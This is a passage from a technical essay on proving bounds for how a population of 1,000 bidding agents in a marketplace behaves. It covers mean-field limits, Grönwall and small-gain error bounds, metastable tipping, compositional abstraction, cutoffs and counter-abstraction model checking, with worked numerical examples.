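where $W(t)$ is the random deviation from the expected change. Once the current shares are given, agents choose independently, so $W(t)$ has a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, as it did for the air conditioners. Let $M(t)$ be the sum of all these deviations up to step $t$. They average zero and partly cancel, so over a fixed horizon $M$ is also of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. An inequality due to Doob extends this from the last step to the whole run: the expected square of the largest value of $|M|$ is at most four times the expected square of its final value.

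Subtracting the equation of the curve shows that the distance $D(t)$ between the actual shares and the curve has three sources: a wrong starting point, the accumulated randomness, and the drift's response to earlier distances, which is at most $L$ times each distance.

$$D(t) \le D(0) + \max_{s\le t}|M(s)| + L\sum_{s<t} D(s)$$

This works like compound interest. Each past error earns interest at rate $L$ per step, and the interest earns interest too. Grönwall's lemma, the standard tool for such inequalities, gives

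$$D(T) \le \Big(D(0) + \max_{t\le T}|M(t)|\Big)\,e^{LT}$$

The exponential doesn't depend on $N$, and the random factor multiplying it shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. A large enough population therefore stays as close to the curve as you like, which proves the theorem. The inequality also holds when all 1,000 agents move at the same step.

Darling and Norris (2008), in *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains*, make the argument in continuous time and add explicit probability bounds. Using an inequality sharper than Doob's, they can often show that the chance of straying further than a given distance from the differential equation's solution falls exponentially in $N$. Warnke does the same for processes that move in steps, each changing the counts by a bounded amount.

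### What the bound gives for 1,000 agents

In a slow version of the marketplace, agents leave their bids standing for a long time. Fifty of the 1,000 agents are bidding, each stops with probability 0.009 per step, and idle agents replace them at the same average rate, regardless of what other agents do. Over 100 steps, about 45 agents stop and 45 start. Each change moves the share by 0.001, so the accumulated randomness has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{90}/1000 \approx 0.0095$. $L$ is about 0.01, because 100 extra bidders would mean roughly one more agent stopping at each step.

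A typical accumulated fluctuation then gives a bound of $0.0095 \times e^{1} \approx 0.026$, or 2.6 percentage points. For 99% confidence over the whole run, the operator has to allow for a fluctuation nearly three times as large, which raises the bound to about 7 points. The share would then stay below about 12%, within the 20% limit.

If instead $L = 0.05$, with the fluctuation unchanged for comparison, the bound becomes $0.0095 \times e^{5} \approx 1.4$. This rules nothing out, because a share always lies between 0 and 1. Lowering the bound to 0.026 again by adding agents would take about three million agents, 3,000 times as many as before.

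Errors in the model grow in the same way. If the starting shares are off by $\lambda$ and the drift is off by at most $\delta$, Warnke derives a bound of

$$(\lambda + \delta T)\,e^{LT}$$

for the resulting distance between two curves. In the slow marketplace, a model that misses one new bidder per step has $\delta = 0.001$. Over 100 steps with $L = 0.01$, the bound from that alone is $0.1 \times e \approx 0.27$, which is more than the 15 points between the usual share and the limit. As with the rounding error for the air conditioners, adding agents doesn't help.

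### Why the exponential is often far too pessimistic

$L$ measures the size of the drift's response but not its direction. A surplus of bidders soon disappears in a market where bidders lose interest quickly, but it can grow in one where agents copy one another. The two markets can have the same $L$, and Grönwall's lemma bounds the error in both as if every error grew.

In the copying marketplace at the start of this section, $L$ is at least 0.5, so over 100 steps the factor $e^{LT}$ is more than $10^{21}$. But when there are too many bidders, 85% of them stop at the next step, and copying replaces only some of them. Near the settled share, this removes more than half of any surplus at each step, so in practice the share strays from the curve by only about one percentage point.

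Darling and Norris call Grönwall's lemma "a blunt instrument" and note that the effect of a disturbance sometimes decays. Their own example is an epidemic in which susceptible people catch a disease from infected people, who later recover or die. With $\lambda$ for the infection rate, and the average infectious period as the unit of time, they prove that

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sup_{t\le T}\|X(t)-x(t)\| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 4e^{-N\varepsilon^2/C}, \qquad C = 18(\lambda+1)\,T\,e^{2LT+1}$$

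One plotted case has 1,000 people and $\lambda = 5$, which gives $L = 10$. For the same $\lambda$, the formula requires a population of about 85 trillion to keep the shares within 10 percentage points of the curve, with probability 0.99, for just one infectious period.

They get round this only for the number of people who eventually catch the disease. Dividing every rate by the number of infected people changes when each event happens, but not the final total. On the new clock, the curve reaches the end of the epidemic at a known, finite time, so the bound need not cover a long horizon. The bound on the final share again has the form $4e^{-N\varepsilon^2/C}$, but now $C$ depends only on $\lambda$ and the share infected at the start. With 10% infected at the start and $\lambda = 5$, the limiting equation gives a final share of 99.4%. This method works because an epidemic runs out of people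 to infect, whereas a marketplace that keeps trading has no such natural end.

When a market settles down, a prover can use the direction of the drift to bound how much error accumulates. If each step multiplies the existing error by at most $\kappa < 1$, the accumulated error is at most $1/(1-\kappa)$ times the largest error introduced in a single step. With $\kappa = 0.5$ that is a factor of 2, however long the run. The prover has to show that errors shrink this way everywhere the shares are likely to go, which requires knowing how agents respond well away from their usual behaviour.

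### Checking one agent against the average of the rest

In the limit of infinitely many agents, the share of agents bidding follows the curve with certainty. The curve for the copying marketplace peaks at about 10%, so the limiting probability of staying under 20% is exactly 1. If the curve crossed 20%, that probability would be exactly 0. The limit therefore can't be used to determine whether the probability for a finite number of agents is 0.98 or 0.999.

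A single agent's behaviour stays random however many other agents there are. Bortolussi and Hillston use this in fluid model checking, a method for verifying properties of one agent in a large population. They first solve the equation for the shares, then put the solution into the transition rates of one agent. This gives a small Markov chain whose rates change over time in a known way, and they check the property on that chain.

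For example, an operator may want to know how likely a new agent is to place a bid within its first five steps. If all agents start idle, the curve gives the share bidding at each step, and the agent's chance of starting to bid rises from 5% at the first step to nearly 10% at the fifth. With these probabilities, the three-state chain gives about a 34% chance of a bid within five steps, compared with about 22% for an agent that ignored the others. The calculation uses only three states, while an exact model would have to track the agent's state together with the number of other agents in each state.

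The justification is a result called the fast simulation theorem. Over any fixed horizon, the probability that the real agent and its stand-in ever differ goes to zero as $N$ grows. The same is true of any fixed number of agents, and in the limit they behave independently of one another. For the epidemic, Darling and Norris put a rate on this. When $N$ is large enough, $k$ people differ from their stand-ins with probability at most

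$$C'\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $C'$ depends on the infection rate and the horizon. The bound grows with $k$, so it covers a handful of agents but becomes useless for the whole population at once.

Bortolussi and Hillston write their properties in continuous stochastic logic, a temporal logic with probabilities, using formulas such as "the probability that the agent bids within five steps is less than 0.4". They prove that, for nearly all thresholds, a formula has the same truth value for the small chain and the real agent above some population size $N_0$. The exceptions are thresholds that exactly equal the limiting probability. The real probability might then approach 0.4 from above and never fall below it. The theorem doesn't show how to calculate $N_0$, so an operator with 1,000 agents can't use it to tell whether 1,000 is enough.

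Bortolussi and Lanciani (2015), in *Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties*, extend the method to requirements with a clock. In their example, 100 of 1,000 agents start infected, and the property is that an agent is reinfected within five time units of recovering. That agent's infection rate is a constant times the share of agents infected on the curve.

Bortolussi and Hillston describe the approximation error as "difficult to control" and the available bounds as "very loose", partly because the bounds depend on the length of the run. They expect the error to be modest in practice, especially in large populations. In an example with clients and servers, they found the approximation quite precise with only 15 agents. This result is encouraging, but it covers one model with one set of parameters and can't replace an error bound in a guarantee. They leave deriving such bounds to future work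 and suspect that the results may be too loose to be useful.

### Better estimates for a finite population

The central-limit approximation restores some of the randomness that the mean-field limit removes. When $N$ is large, the deviation from the curve, multiplied by $\sqrt N$, is approximately normal. A second equation gives the variance of this scaled deviation from the slope of the drift and the size of the noise. In the copying marketplace, the share bidding settles at 8.7% with a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point, so the operator's limit is more than 11 standard deviations away.

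This calculation suggests that a breach is almost impossible, but doesn't prove it. The theorem behind the approximation describes the bulk of the distribution as $N$ grows without bound. A breach is far out in the tail, where the true probability may be many times larger than the normal approximation gives. The proven tail bounds for independent agents don't apply directly here, because each agent's choice depends on the others' earlier choices.

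Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi (2017), in *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations*, apply the central-limit approximation to collective properties by estimating the probability that the share of agents with some property is above or below a threshold. This is close to what the marketplace operator wants. Their example is a computer worm in a network whose machines are susceptible, infected or patched. For smaller populations they add two refinements. The system size expansion includes further terms in powers of the population size, and moment closure uses equations for the mean, variance and higher moments. Each moment equation depends on the next higher moment, so the researcher has to cut off the chain by assuming a shape for the distribution, and can't tell from the equations alone whether that assumption is wrong.

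Nicolas Gast and Benny Van Houdt developed a refined mean-field correction, which adjusts the average. In a finite population, the average share usually differs slightly from the curve, because the drift is not a straight line. On the marketplace, the number of new bidders depends on the product of the share bidding and the share idle. When more agents than usual are bidding, fewer than usual are idle, so the average of the product is a little below the product of the averages. For smooth models, Gast and Van Houdt write the long-run average as

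$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^{(N)}\big] = x^* + \frac{V}{N} + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $x^*$ is the point at which the curve settles. They calculate $V$ from the derivatives of the drift and the covariance of the noise. For the copying marketplace, $V$ is about $-0.075$ for the share bidding. With 1,000 agents, the average is lower than 8.7% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. With 10 agents, the same formula would lower it by about three quarters of a point.

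The correction is useful for small populations, and the $1/N$ term is a proven result about large $N$. But the formula doesn't bound the smaller terms at $N = 1{,}000$, so it gives only an estimate there, as the central-limit approximation does. To calculate the error term $\varepsilon$ in a guarantee, the operator still needs a Grönwall-type bound or a tighter one that uses the direction of the drift.

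### Runs without a fixed end

Kurtz's theorem applies to a fixed time horizon as the population grows. A real marketplace is the reverse case, because its number of agents is fixed and it may run for years.

In Bortolussi and Lanciani's infection model, the mean-field equation gives the wrong long-run answer. Infected agents recover, and susceptible agents catch the infection only from infected ones. If the infection rate is twice the recovery rate, the infected share in the equation settles permanently at one half. In any finite population, however, all the infected agents will eventually happen to recover before passing the infection on, and the infected share will then stay at zero because nobody is left to restart the infection. In a large population this takes so long that the equation is accurate for practical purposes.

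Bortolussi and Hillston (2015), in *Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models*, cite a theorem for equations whose solutions all approach a single resting point, wherever they start. If each finite population also has a unique long-run distribution, that distribution concentrates around the resting point as $N$ grows, so a large population is probably close to it at any given late moment. A requirement that the share *always* stays under 20% is harder to meet. In an endless run of the copying marketplace, more than 200 agents will at some point bid at once, because this has a tiny chance of happening at every step.

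The theorem doesn't apply when there are two attractors. Suppose an idle agent is swayed only when it sees several others bidding, so that its rate of starting to bid is $0.00395 + 0.526b^2$ per step. Each bidder stops at a rate of 0.1 per step, nobody withdraws, and agents act one at a time. The drift is then zero when the share of agents bidding is 5%, 20% or 75%. The operator's limit of 20% is now a tipping point, below which the share falls back towards 5% and above which it climbs towards 75%.

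On the curve, a market that starts at 5% stays at 5%. A finite market can cross the tipping point by luck. At every share between 5% and 20%, agents stop bidding faster than others start, so the climb is against the odds at each step, and these odds multiply. For a model like this, the average waiting time grows like $e^{NS}$, where $S$ adds up the logarithms of the odds along the way:

$$S = \int_{0.05}^{0.20} \ln\frac{0.1\,b}{(0.00395+0.526b^2)(1-b)}\,db \approx 0.0175$$

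The standard large-population formula also supplies a factor in front, which is about 256 steps here. It gives these rough averages:

| Agents | Average wait before the market tips |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 steps |
| 200 | 8,600 steps |
| 500 | 1.7 million steps |
| 1,000 | 11 billion steps |

Every extra 100 agents make the wait before tipping nearly six times as long. For 1,000 agents and a run of 100 steps, the risk of tipping is negligible, and the curve describes the market well.

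The smaller market behaves very differently from its curve. After it tips from 5% to 75%, the 100 agents take about three million steps on average to return to 5%, because a fall from 75% is much less likely than a rise from 5%. Over a long enough run, the market spends more than 99.9% of its time near 75%, even though it started at a stable point and none of the agents changed.

Even a large population can tip quickly if the tipping point is close. If the operator's agents had slightly different rates, so that the market still rested at 5% but tipped at 10%, $S$ would fall to about 0.0018, a tenth of its former value. A market of 1,000 agents would then tip after about 1,700 steps on average, almost as soon as the earlier market of 100.

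## Adding up errors across a network of unlike agents

Mean-field methods need large groups of interchangeable agents, but if each of the 1,000 owners on the marketplace writes different instructions, every agent may be different. With composition, the prover replaces each agent with a simpler model of that agent, bounds the error of each replacement, and then works out how much the errors can build up as the agents react to one another.

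For 1,000 agents with three local states each, separate models have 3,000 states in total, while a joint model has $3^{1000}$. But each agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours, and the simplified network replaces those neighbours with slightly inaccurate models. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (Mallik, Schmuck and colleagues, 2016) treats the error in a neighbour's model as a disturbance, an input that the agent can't control but that stays within a known limit.

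### Simulation functions

A simulation function $V(x,\hat x)$ measures how far a real agent in state $x$ is from its model in state $\hat x$. It is always at least as large as the difference between their outputs, so if $V$ is small, the two look alike from outside. It must also shrink over time, apart from any new error that enters. With steps and constants, the condition is

$$V(x',\hat x') \le \kappa\,V(x,\hat x) + \mu\,|w-\hat w| + \psi$$

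Here $x'$ and $\hat x'$ are the next states, $w$ is what the real agent receives from its neighbours, and $\hat w$ is what the model receives. The constant $\kappa < 1$ is the fraction of the old error that remains after one step, $\mu$ measures how strongly the neighbours' errors affect the agent's error, and $\psi$ is the new error introduced by simplification, such as rounding. Rungger and Zamani (2015), in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, state the condition in continuous time, with general functions in place of the constants and an extra term for the size of the control input. For systems with noise, the condition applies to the expected value of $V$.

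The inequality has to hold for all states and all inputs from neighbours. If the agent has a controller, the proof is easier, because for every action in the model, it is enough that at least one action of the real agent keeps the inequality true. The rule that picks this action is called an interface function, and it turns a controller designed for the simple model into one for the real agent.

If the neighbours' errors never exceed $d$, the agent's own error settles at or below $e + g\,d$, where

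$$e = \frac{\psi}{1-\kappa}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu}{1-\kappa}$$

The agent's gain $g$ is the fraction of its neighbours' error that it passes on. For example, if $\kappa = 0.6$, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\psi = 0.004$, then $e = 0.01$ and $g = 0.5$.

### From two agents to a thousand

Suppose two agents read each other's messages, and each has the same $e$ and $g$. If neither error ever exceeds $E$, then $E$ is at most $e + gE$, which gives

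$$E \le \frac{e}{1-g}$$

The formula adds up an error $e$ in one agent and its later effects, which reach the other agent as $ge$, return as $g^2e$, and so on. If $e$ is one percentage point, the total is 2 points for $g = 0.5$ and 20 points for $g = 0.95$.

At $g = 1$ every echo is as large as the one before, and above 1 each is larger, so the sum grows without limit. The sum over a fixed number of exchanges is still finite, but it soon becomes too large to be useful. After 100 exchanges it is $100e$ for $g = 1$ and about $138{,}000e$ for $g = 1.1$. The errors may not grow when the gain is 1 or more, but we can't rule out growth with this argument.

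The simplest small-gain condition, for two unlike agents, is that the product of their gains must be below 1. One agent may therefore amplify errors if the other damps them enough. If the gains are 2 and 0.3, and each agent has one percentage point of error of its own, the first agent's total error stays within 7.5 points and the second's within 3.25. The condition always holds when influence runs in only one direction, because an agent's error then can't return to it through the other agent.

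If $N$ agents all influence one another with the same pairwise gain, each of them hears $N-1$ others, and the bound becomes

$$E \le \frac{e}{1-(N-1)\,g}$$

The pairwise gain must therefore stay below $1/(N-1)$, which is about 0.001 for 1,000 agents. In the copying marketplace, one extra bidder raises an idle agent's chance of bidding by 0.0005. This is half the limit before the prover divides by $1-\kappa$ to account for errors that persist.

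When the gains differ, the prover arranges them in a matrix. Rungger and Zamani show that, in the linear case, a spectral radius below 1 is enough. The spectral radius is the factor by which errors eventually multiply in each round of influence. Suppose 999 buyers all read one price-comparison agent, which also reads all of them. If each buyer responds to the comparison agent with a gain of 0.5, and the agent responds to each buyer with a gain of 0.001, the spectral radius is about 0.71. If the agent's gain is 0.003, the radius rises to 1.22 and the condition no longer guarantees a bound, although the agent still hardly reacts to any single buyer.

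Even when the condition holds, some versions of the bound add up the errors of all the subsystems and so get worse as the network grows. *Compositional (In)finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) uses a version in which the overall error depends only on the worst subsystem. This suits the marketplace, because the share of agents bidding is an average and its error can't exceed that of the worst agent. The limit on influence remains, however, because each agent's gain now has to cover the case in which all its neighbours are wrong at once.

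### When influences cancel

A small-gain condition, like the Lipschitz constant in Grönwall's lemma, measures only the size of each influence, while a dissipativity condition can also use its direction. The name comes from physics, where a dissipative system can't store more energy than it takes in. Each agent gets a storage function, which is like a simulation function except that the term for the neighbours' influence can be negative. The prover weights each agent suitably, adds up these terms across the network, and checks that the total is never positive. If so, the weighted sum of the storage functions is a simulation function for the network.

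Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional Construction of Infinite Abstractions for Networks of Stochastic Control Systems*, apply this to a network with 222 state variables, all connected to one another. When their equations are combined with the interface function, the error in each variable at the next step is

$$-0.4 \times (\text{its own error}) + 0.9 \times (\text{average error of the others}) + \text{noise}$$

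If all the errors are equal, each one halves at every step, since $-0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5$, and every other pattern shrinks faster. A bound that ignored the signs would allow errors to grow by a factor of 1.3 at each step. The dissipativity condition holds here for a network of any size, but the individual links get weaker as the network grows, because the researchers divide the total influence of 0.9 among all the other variables.

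Connecting an unstable subsystem to others can stabilise it. Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems*, give an example in which one subsystem grows by 1% per step on its own. Conditions that consider each subsystem separately reject it. Once it is connected to a second subsystem, its state after two steps contains only 0.29 of its original state, plus 0.38 of its neighbour's. The researchers therefore check the condition over several steps at a time. This means that controllers may act only once in each such period, and the error bound holds only at the end of it. The marketplace requirement covers every step, so the prover would need a separate argument for the steps in between.

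### Merging agents that differ

Composition can also merge unlike agents into a single model. In the earlier example, averaging quick and slow bidders gave a badly wrong answer with no bound on the error. Smith, Arcak and Zamani (2018), in *Approximate abstractions of control systems with an application to aggregation*, add a term to the simulation function for the mismatch between the merged agents and the model that replaces them. They call this extended function a practical simulation function and use the method to regulate temperature in three zones of a building.

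The paper's smallest example merges two subsystems that receive the same input but return to zero at different speeds. The paper's inequality bounds the long-run error in the average of the two at 1.32 times the largest value that the merged state reaches. With a constant input, the actual error is only about 7%. The example shows how much a valid bound can overstate the error, although it is meant to illustrate the definition, and a better interface function could tighten the bound.

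### Promises that depend on one another

Assume-guarantee reasoning does not use gains. It involves proving that each agent meets its specification as long as the others meet theirs. This works if the dependence runs one way. For example, if Ann's agent meets its specification whatever happens, and Bob's meets its specification if Ann's does, then both agents meet their specifications.

This reasoning fails if the promises form a circle. Suppose Ann's agent promises to bid rarely as long as Bob's does, and Bob's promises to bid rarely as long as Ann's does. Both promises hold even if both agents bid at every step, because neither agent's condition is met. Rungger and Zamani note that circular reasoning needs additional assumptions. One common solution is to order the promises in time, so that each agent bids rarely up to step $t+1$ if the other has done so up to step $t$. If both start by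 bidding rarely, the prover can then show, one step at a time, that neither agent is ever the first to break its promise.

When agents choose randomly, each promise holds only with some probability, and the chances of failure add up. With 1,000 agents and 100 steps, there are 100,000 occasions on which an agent could be the first to fail. To get an overall success probability of 0.99 by adding up these risks, the prover needs a failure probability of at most one in ten million on each occasion. Running a language-model agent a few thousand times could not establish a bound that low.

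### The large demonstrations

Mallik and colleagues controlled a simulated network of 200 subsystems, arranged in 100 pairs, with 400 state variables in total. Each subsystem had to reach a target region without hitting an obstacle. Its controller treated neighbouring subsystems as adversaries and didn't communicate with their controllers. The dynamics were linear and had no noise. Each subsystem was stable by itself, and the links between subsystems were weak, with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3.

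There were only two kinds of subsystem, so the researchers computed two controllers, each for a system with two variables, and copied them 100 times. They calculated a spectral radius of 0.46 for three pairs, and it is the same for 100 pairs because each pair influences the next one but never the one before. The allowed error was 0.7 per subsystem and the targets were circles with a radius of less than 1, so the controllers had to aim for a small area in the middle of each target.

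The 222-variable network is nonlinear and noisy. Lavaei and colleagues divide it into three subsystems of 74 variables each and replace each subsystem with a single variable. They prove that, with probability at least 0.9, the outputs of the full network and the three-variable model differ by at most 1 throughout 10 steps. In 10,000 simulated runs, the difference stayed within 0.04 with the same probability, so the proven bound is about 25 times the simulated error.

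This result relies on favourable assumptions. The controller acts directly on all 222 variables and cancels the nonlinear term, a sine function. All the variables start at the same value, and in the equations as printed, the same noise affects all 74 variables in a subsystem. The variables in each subsystem therefore stay equal throughout the run, so one number can describe them exactly. A population of agents with 74 different sets of instructions would be much harder to compress.

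The guarantee also weakens with time. For 100 steps, the paper's formula gives a probability of only about 0.33 that the difference stays within 1. The marketplace operator wants 0.99, which would require allowing a difference of about 10, but the region in which the outputs must stay extends only 14 in each direction from zero.

To turn such a bound into a guarantee about the real system, the prover tightens the specification for the model. Suppose that, with probability at least 0.995, the share of agents bidding in the composed marketplace model stays within 3 percentage points of the true share throughout 100 steps. To show that the true share stays below 20%, the prover checks that the model's share stays below 17%. If it does so with probability 0.998, the true share stays below 20% with probability at least $0.998 - 0.005 = 0.993$.

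The road-traffic example in the 2019 paper by Lavaei and colleagues is closer to the marketplace because its specification also limits crowding. Fifty stretches of road form a ring, and the controllers must keep the density below 20 vehicles in each stretch. The model runs in discrete steps and includes random noise. The researchers build a finite Markov decision process for each stretch and combine them, using the ring structure to satisfy the dissipativity condition. They also apply their method to 500 nonlinear subsystems that are all connected to one another.

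The 2018 paper on worst-subsystem bounds covers a circular building with 1,000 rooms, in which controllers regulate the temperature for a limited time. Its finite models require incremental input-to-state stability, which means that the states of two copies of a subsystem must converge if they receive the same inputs, wherever they start. With this requirement, the error bound does not grow without limit as the noise shrinks, unlike the rounding bound for the air conditioners. A room meets the requirement because the effect of its starting temperature fades. A language-model agent with a written note saying "never trust seller 12" may behave differently from a copy without the note for as long as it keeps the note.

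### Measuring the gain of an agent that reads messages

In all these demonstrations, the researchers could calculate the gains from known equations. For a language-model agent that reads other agents' messages, they would have to measure the gains, and they would first need to define a distance between messages. Comparing the text would not work, because "bid 40" and "bid 400" differ by one character although the second bid is ten times the first.

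One workable way to measure both error and gain is to compare probabilities. The error in a sender's model is the largest difference between the model's probability and the sender's actual probability for any set of messages. The reader's gain is the most that swapping one message for another can change the probability of anything the reader does or writes next. If an agent bids with probability 0.30 after one message and 0.05 after another, its gain is at least 0.25.

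On this scale, the gain from a single message can't exceed 1, but an agent that follows instructions can come very close if it nearly always bids when told to bid and hardly ever bids when told to wait. The gains from all senders add up, so three senders with a gain of 0.4 each bring the total to 1.2. Messages also stay in the transcript, where they can keep affecting the reader. If a sender writes at every step, and each message shifts the reader's chance of bidding by 0.05 for the next 30 steps, that sender alone contributes 1.5. The reader's responses to prices and to the share of agents bidding count towards the same total.

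The limit has to hold for every pair of messages and every transcript, and tests can't show this. Testing random pairs can show at most that exceptions are rare, and other agents may deliberately find those exceptions. If agents could send only a few permitted messages, a tester could cover every pair. Five messages make only ten pairs, and each could be tried many times, though still not with every possible transcript.

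The operator could also enforce a low gain without knowing anything about the agents. If a relay delivers each message with probability $p$ and otherwise substitutes a fixed text, the gain from that message is at most $p$, however the reader responds. To keep the total below 1, the relay must deliver, on average, fewer than one message to each reader in the whole period the reader remembers. That would prove the bound but leave the agents with almost no way to communicate.

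Dissipativity might allow more communication if agents reliably bid less when they learn that others are bidding more. The tester would then have to measure the direction of each response as well as its size, and show that these corrections outweigh any copying of higher bids across the whole network. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever an owner changed an agent's instructions, because a few agents that raise their bids when others do could reverse the result.

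## Proofs that hold for any number of agents

A rule such as "bid when at least 60 others are bidding" has no Lipschitz constant, so most of the bounds so far do not apply to it. Parameterised model checking does not need smooth responses. The prover writes one template, listing an agent's local states and the actions available in each, and treats every agent as a copy of it. The copies interact with a shared environment, which on the marketplace could be the operator's software. The prover then checks whether a property holds for every population size $N$.

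A proof that holds for any number of agents would suit an operator who doesn't know how many buyers to expect, although in most of the methods below the number of agents, $N$, can't change during a run. The agents can differ from one another. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) allows several templates, with any number of agents built from each. But 1,000 owners with different instructions might need 1,000 templates, and the proof wouldn't cover a new owner whose agent fits none of them.

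### Why no algorithm works for every template

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The marketplace can illustrate why. A machine with two counters can run any computer program if it can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. The number of bidding agents can serve as one counter and the number of withdrawn agents as the other. The operator's software adds one to the first counter by moving an idle agent to bidding, and subtracts one by moving a bidding agent back to idle. To test for zero, it tries an action that needs every agent's permission, which no bidding agent gives.

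With $N$ agents, the counters can't go above $N$, so a small market may run out of agents before the program finishes. If the program halts, a large enough market will run it to the end. Proving that no market of any size reaches the halting state would therefore prove that the program runs forever, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

Researchers make the problem solvable by restricting which properties they try to prove or how agents communicate. For example, agents might communicate only by passing a token around a ring. Researchers can also remove the test for zero, which makes the system a Petri net, also known as a vector addition system. An algorithm can then decide whether the population can reach a given configuration. However, *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) cites a proof that this problem is Ackermann-complete,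 so its worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a population size from which adding more agents cannot change whether a property holds. Checking the property at the cutoff therefore shows whether it holds for every larger population.

Suppose we want to know whether the 60-bidder rule can ever affect Ann's agent. It can't in a population of 60, because her agent has only 59 others to watch. The rule can affect her agent once there are 61 agents, and it still can in larger populations because the extra agents might all stay idle. The cutoff is 61, so checking every size up to 61 settles the question for all sizes, even though the agents' behaviour jumps.

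Adding an agent can make a possible outcome impossible. For example, if the market closes only when every agent agrees, a 62nd agent could keep open a market that 61 agents could have closed. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, give a condition that rules this out. Roughly, any extra agent must always be able to reach a state that permits the joint action. Their tool searches for a cutoff by checking this condition for increasing numbers of agents, but the search may never end, because some systems have no cutoff.

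They tested it on the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm of robots together. A robot that loses contact with its neighbours turns round, and one that regains contact turns left or right at random. The robots moved on a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap round. The property tested was that every robot knows it will be in contact infinitely often.

The tool found a cutoff of three robots in about nine minutes, then checked the three-robot system, which has 177,243 states, in 15 seconds. The property holds for two robots but fails for three and therefore for every larger swarm. In the failing run, two robots go east together and the third goes west. The third loses contact and turns round, but never catches up because it travels at the same speed as the others. Testing only two robots would have led to the wrong conclusion, and a direct check of seven robots timed out.

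Cutoffs are older than this work. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) traces them to results by Emerson and Namjoshi on symmetric rings. Later researchers extended those results to programs that create new threads as they run. These cutoffs apply to questions about what is possible, but the marketplace requirement is about probability, and the chance that 60 others bid at once changes with every agent added. In 2022, Lomuscio and Pirovano knew of no cutoff results for systems with randomness.

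### Recording which states are occupied

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) handle randomness without a cutoff. Their abstract model follows the environment and a few named agents exactly. For all the other agents, it records only which local states are occupied, not how many agents occupy each. If agents in a market have three local states, there are seven possible sets of occupied states, such as {idle} or {idle, bidding}, whether there are ten agents or a million. Tracking exact counts for 1,000 agents would mean distinguishing 501,501 combinations.

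When an unnamed agent acts, the model needs to know whether it leaves its old state empty. In a growing transition, at least one other agent is in the same state, so that state stays in the set, and the acting agent may add a new one. In a shrinking transition, the agent was alone there, so the old state drops out if the agent leaves. Suppose the set is {idle, bidding} and a bidder acts, with the transition probabilities used earlier:

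| What the bidder does | Probability | New set if others are bidding (growing) | New set if it was the only bidder (shrinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes idle | 0.80 | {idle, bidding} | {idle} |
| Keeps bidding | 0.15 | {idle, bidding} | {idle, bidding} |
| Withdraws | 0.05 | {idle, bidding, withdrawn} | {idle, withdrawn} |

In these models, agents usually act one at a time, in an order nobody knows in advance. A scheduler is a rule that picks the next agent and its action. The prover assumes the scheduler that makes the bad outcome most likely. In the abstract model, the scheduler also chooses between growing and shrinking.

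If $\hat S(m)$ is the abstract model with $m$ named agents, $S(n)$ is the real system with $n$ agents, and $\psi$ is the bad outcome, the main theorem is

$$\hat S(m) \models P^{\max}_{\le x}[\psi] \;\Rightarrow\; S(n) \models P^{\max}_{\le x}[\psi] \quad \text{for every } n > m$$

If the bad outcome has probability at most $x$ under the worst scheduler in the abstract model, the same limit holds in every population larger than $m$. Lomuscio and Pirovano prove this by taking any scheduler for a real population and building a matching one for the abstract model. The matching scheduler picks a growing transition when the acting agent shares its state with another unnamed agent, and a shrinking one otherwise. The probability of each abstract path then equals the total probability of the real paths it represents, so the worst abstract scheduler is at least as bad as the worst real one.

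Here is a small version for the buying agents. All of them start idle, and a public board shows whether anyone has bid yet. An idle agent that gets a turn bids with probability 0.05 while the board is empty and 0.30 afterwards. We want to bound the probability of two bids within five turns, counting an agent's choice and the posting of its bid as one turn. The worst scheduler always picks an idle agent. If the first bid comes on turn $j$, there are $5-j$ turns left for the second, so the probability is

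$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} 0.95^{\,j-1}\times 0.05\times\big(1-0.7^{\,5-j}\big) \approx 0.105$$

The bound holds for any number of buyers, but it covers only five turns in total across all the agents, which would pass almost instantly in a market of two million. If each of 1,000 agents acts 100 times, the run has 100,000 turns, and the worst-case probability of two bids is practically 1.

Lomuscio and Pirovano tested their method on robots that search for food and carry it back to a nest. They proved that, however many robots there are, the probability of delivering two units within 6 time steps is at most 0.5. For 14 steps, the lowest upper bound they could prove, of those they tried, was 0.99. The abstract model for these checks had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. When food could be one step further away, the model had 604,125 states and took 140 seconds. Most of the larger versions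 exceeded the 150-second time limit.

The method does not depend on $N$, but the number of possible sets doubles with each extra local state. Twenty local states give about a million sets, and the 1,404 states of the air-conditioner model would give a number with 423 digits.

### Why a limit of 20% is awkward

Even after discarding the counts, the model can bound the probability that Ann's agent ever withdraws, or that the market ever has no bidders. The environment can also keep a small count, as it did for the two units of food. But the set {idle, bidding} describes both a market with one bidder among 1,000 agents and a market with 999, so it can't show whether more than 20% of agents are bidding.

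The missing counts can also make the model too pessimistic. If one agent starts bidding, the set becomes {idle, bidding}, and the scheduler may then choose growing transitions from "bidding" any number of times. The model therefore allows a thousand agents to move from bidding to withdrawn although only one ever started to bid. Such paths can prevent the method from proving a true bound, although they can't make it approve a false one. A failed check on the abstract model therefore gives no information about the real populations.

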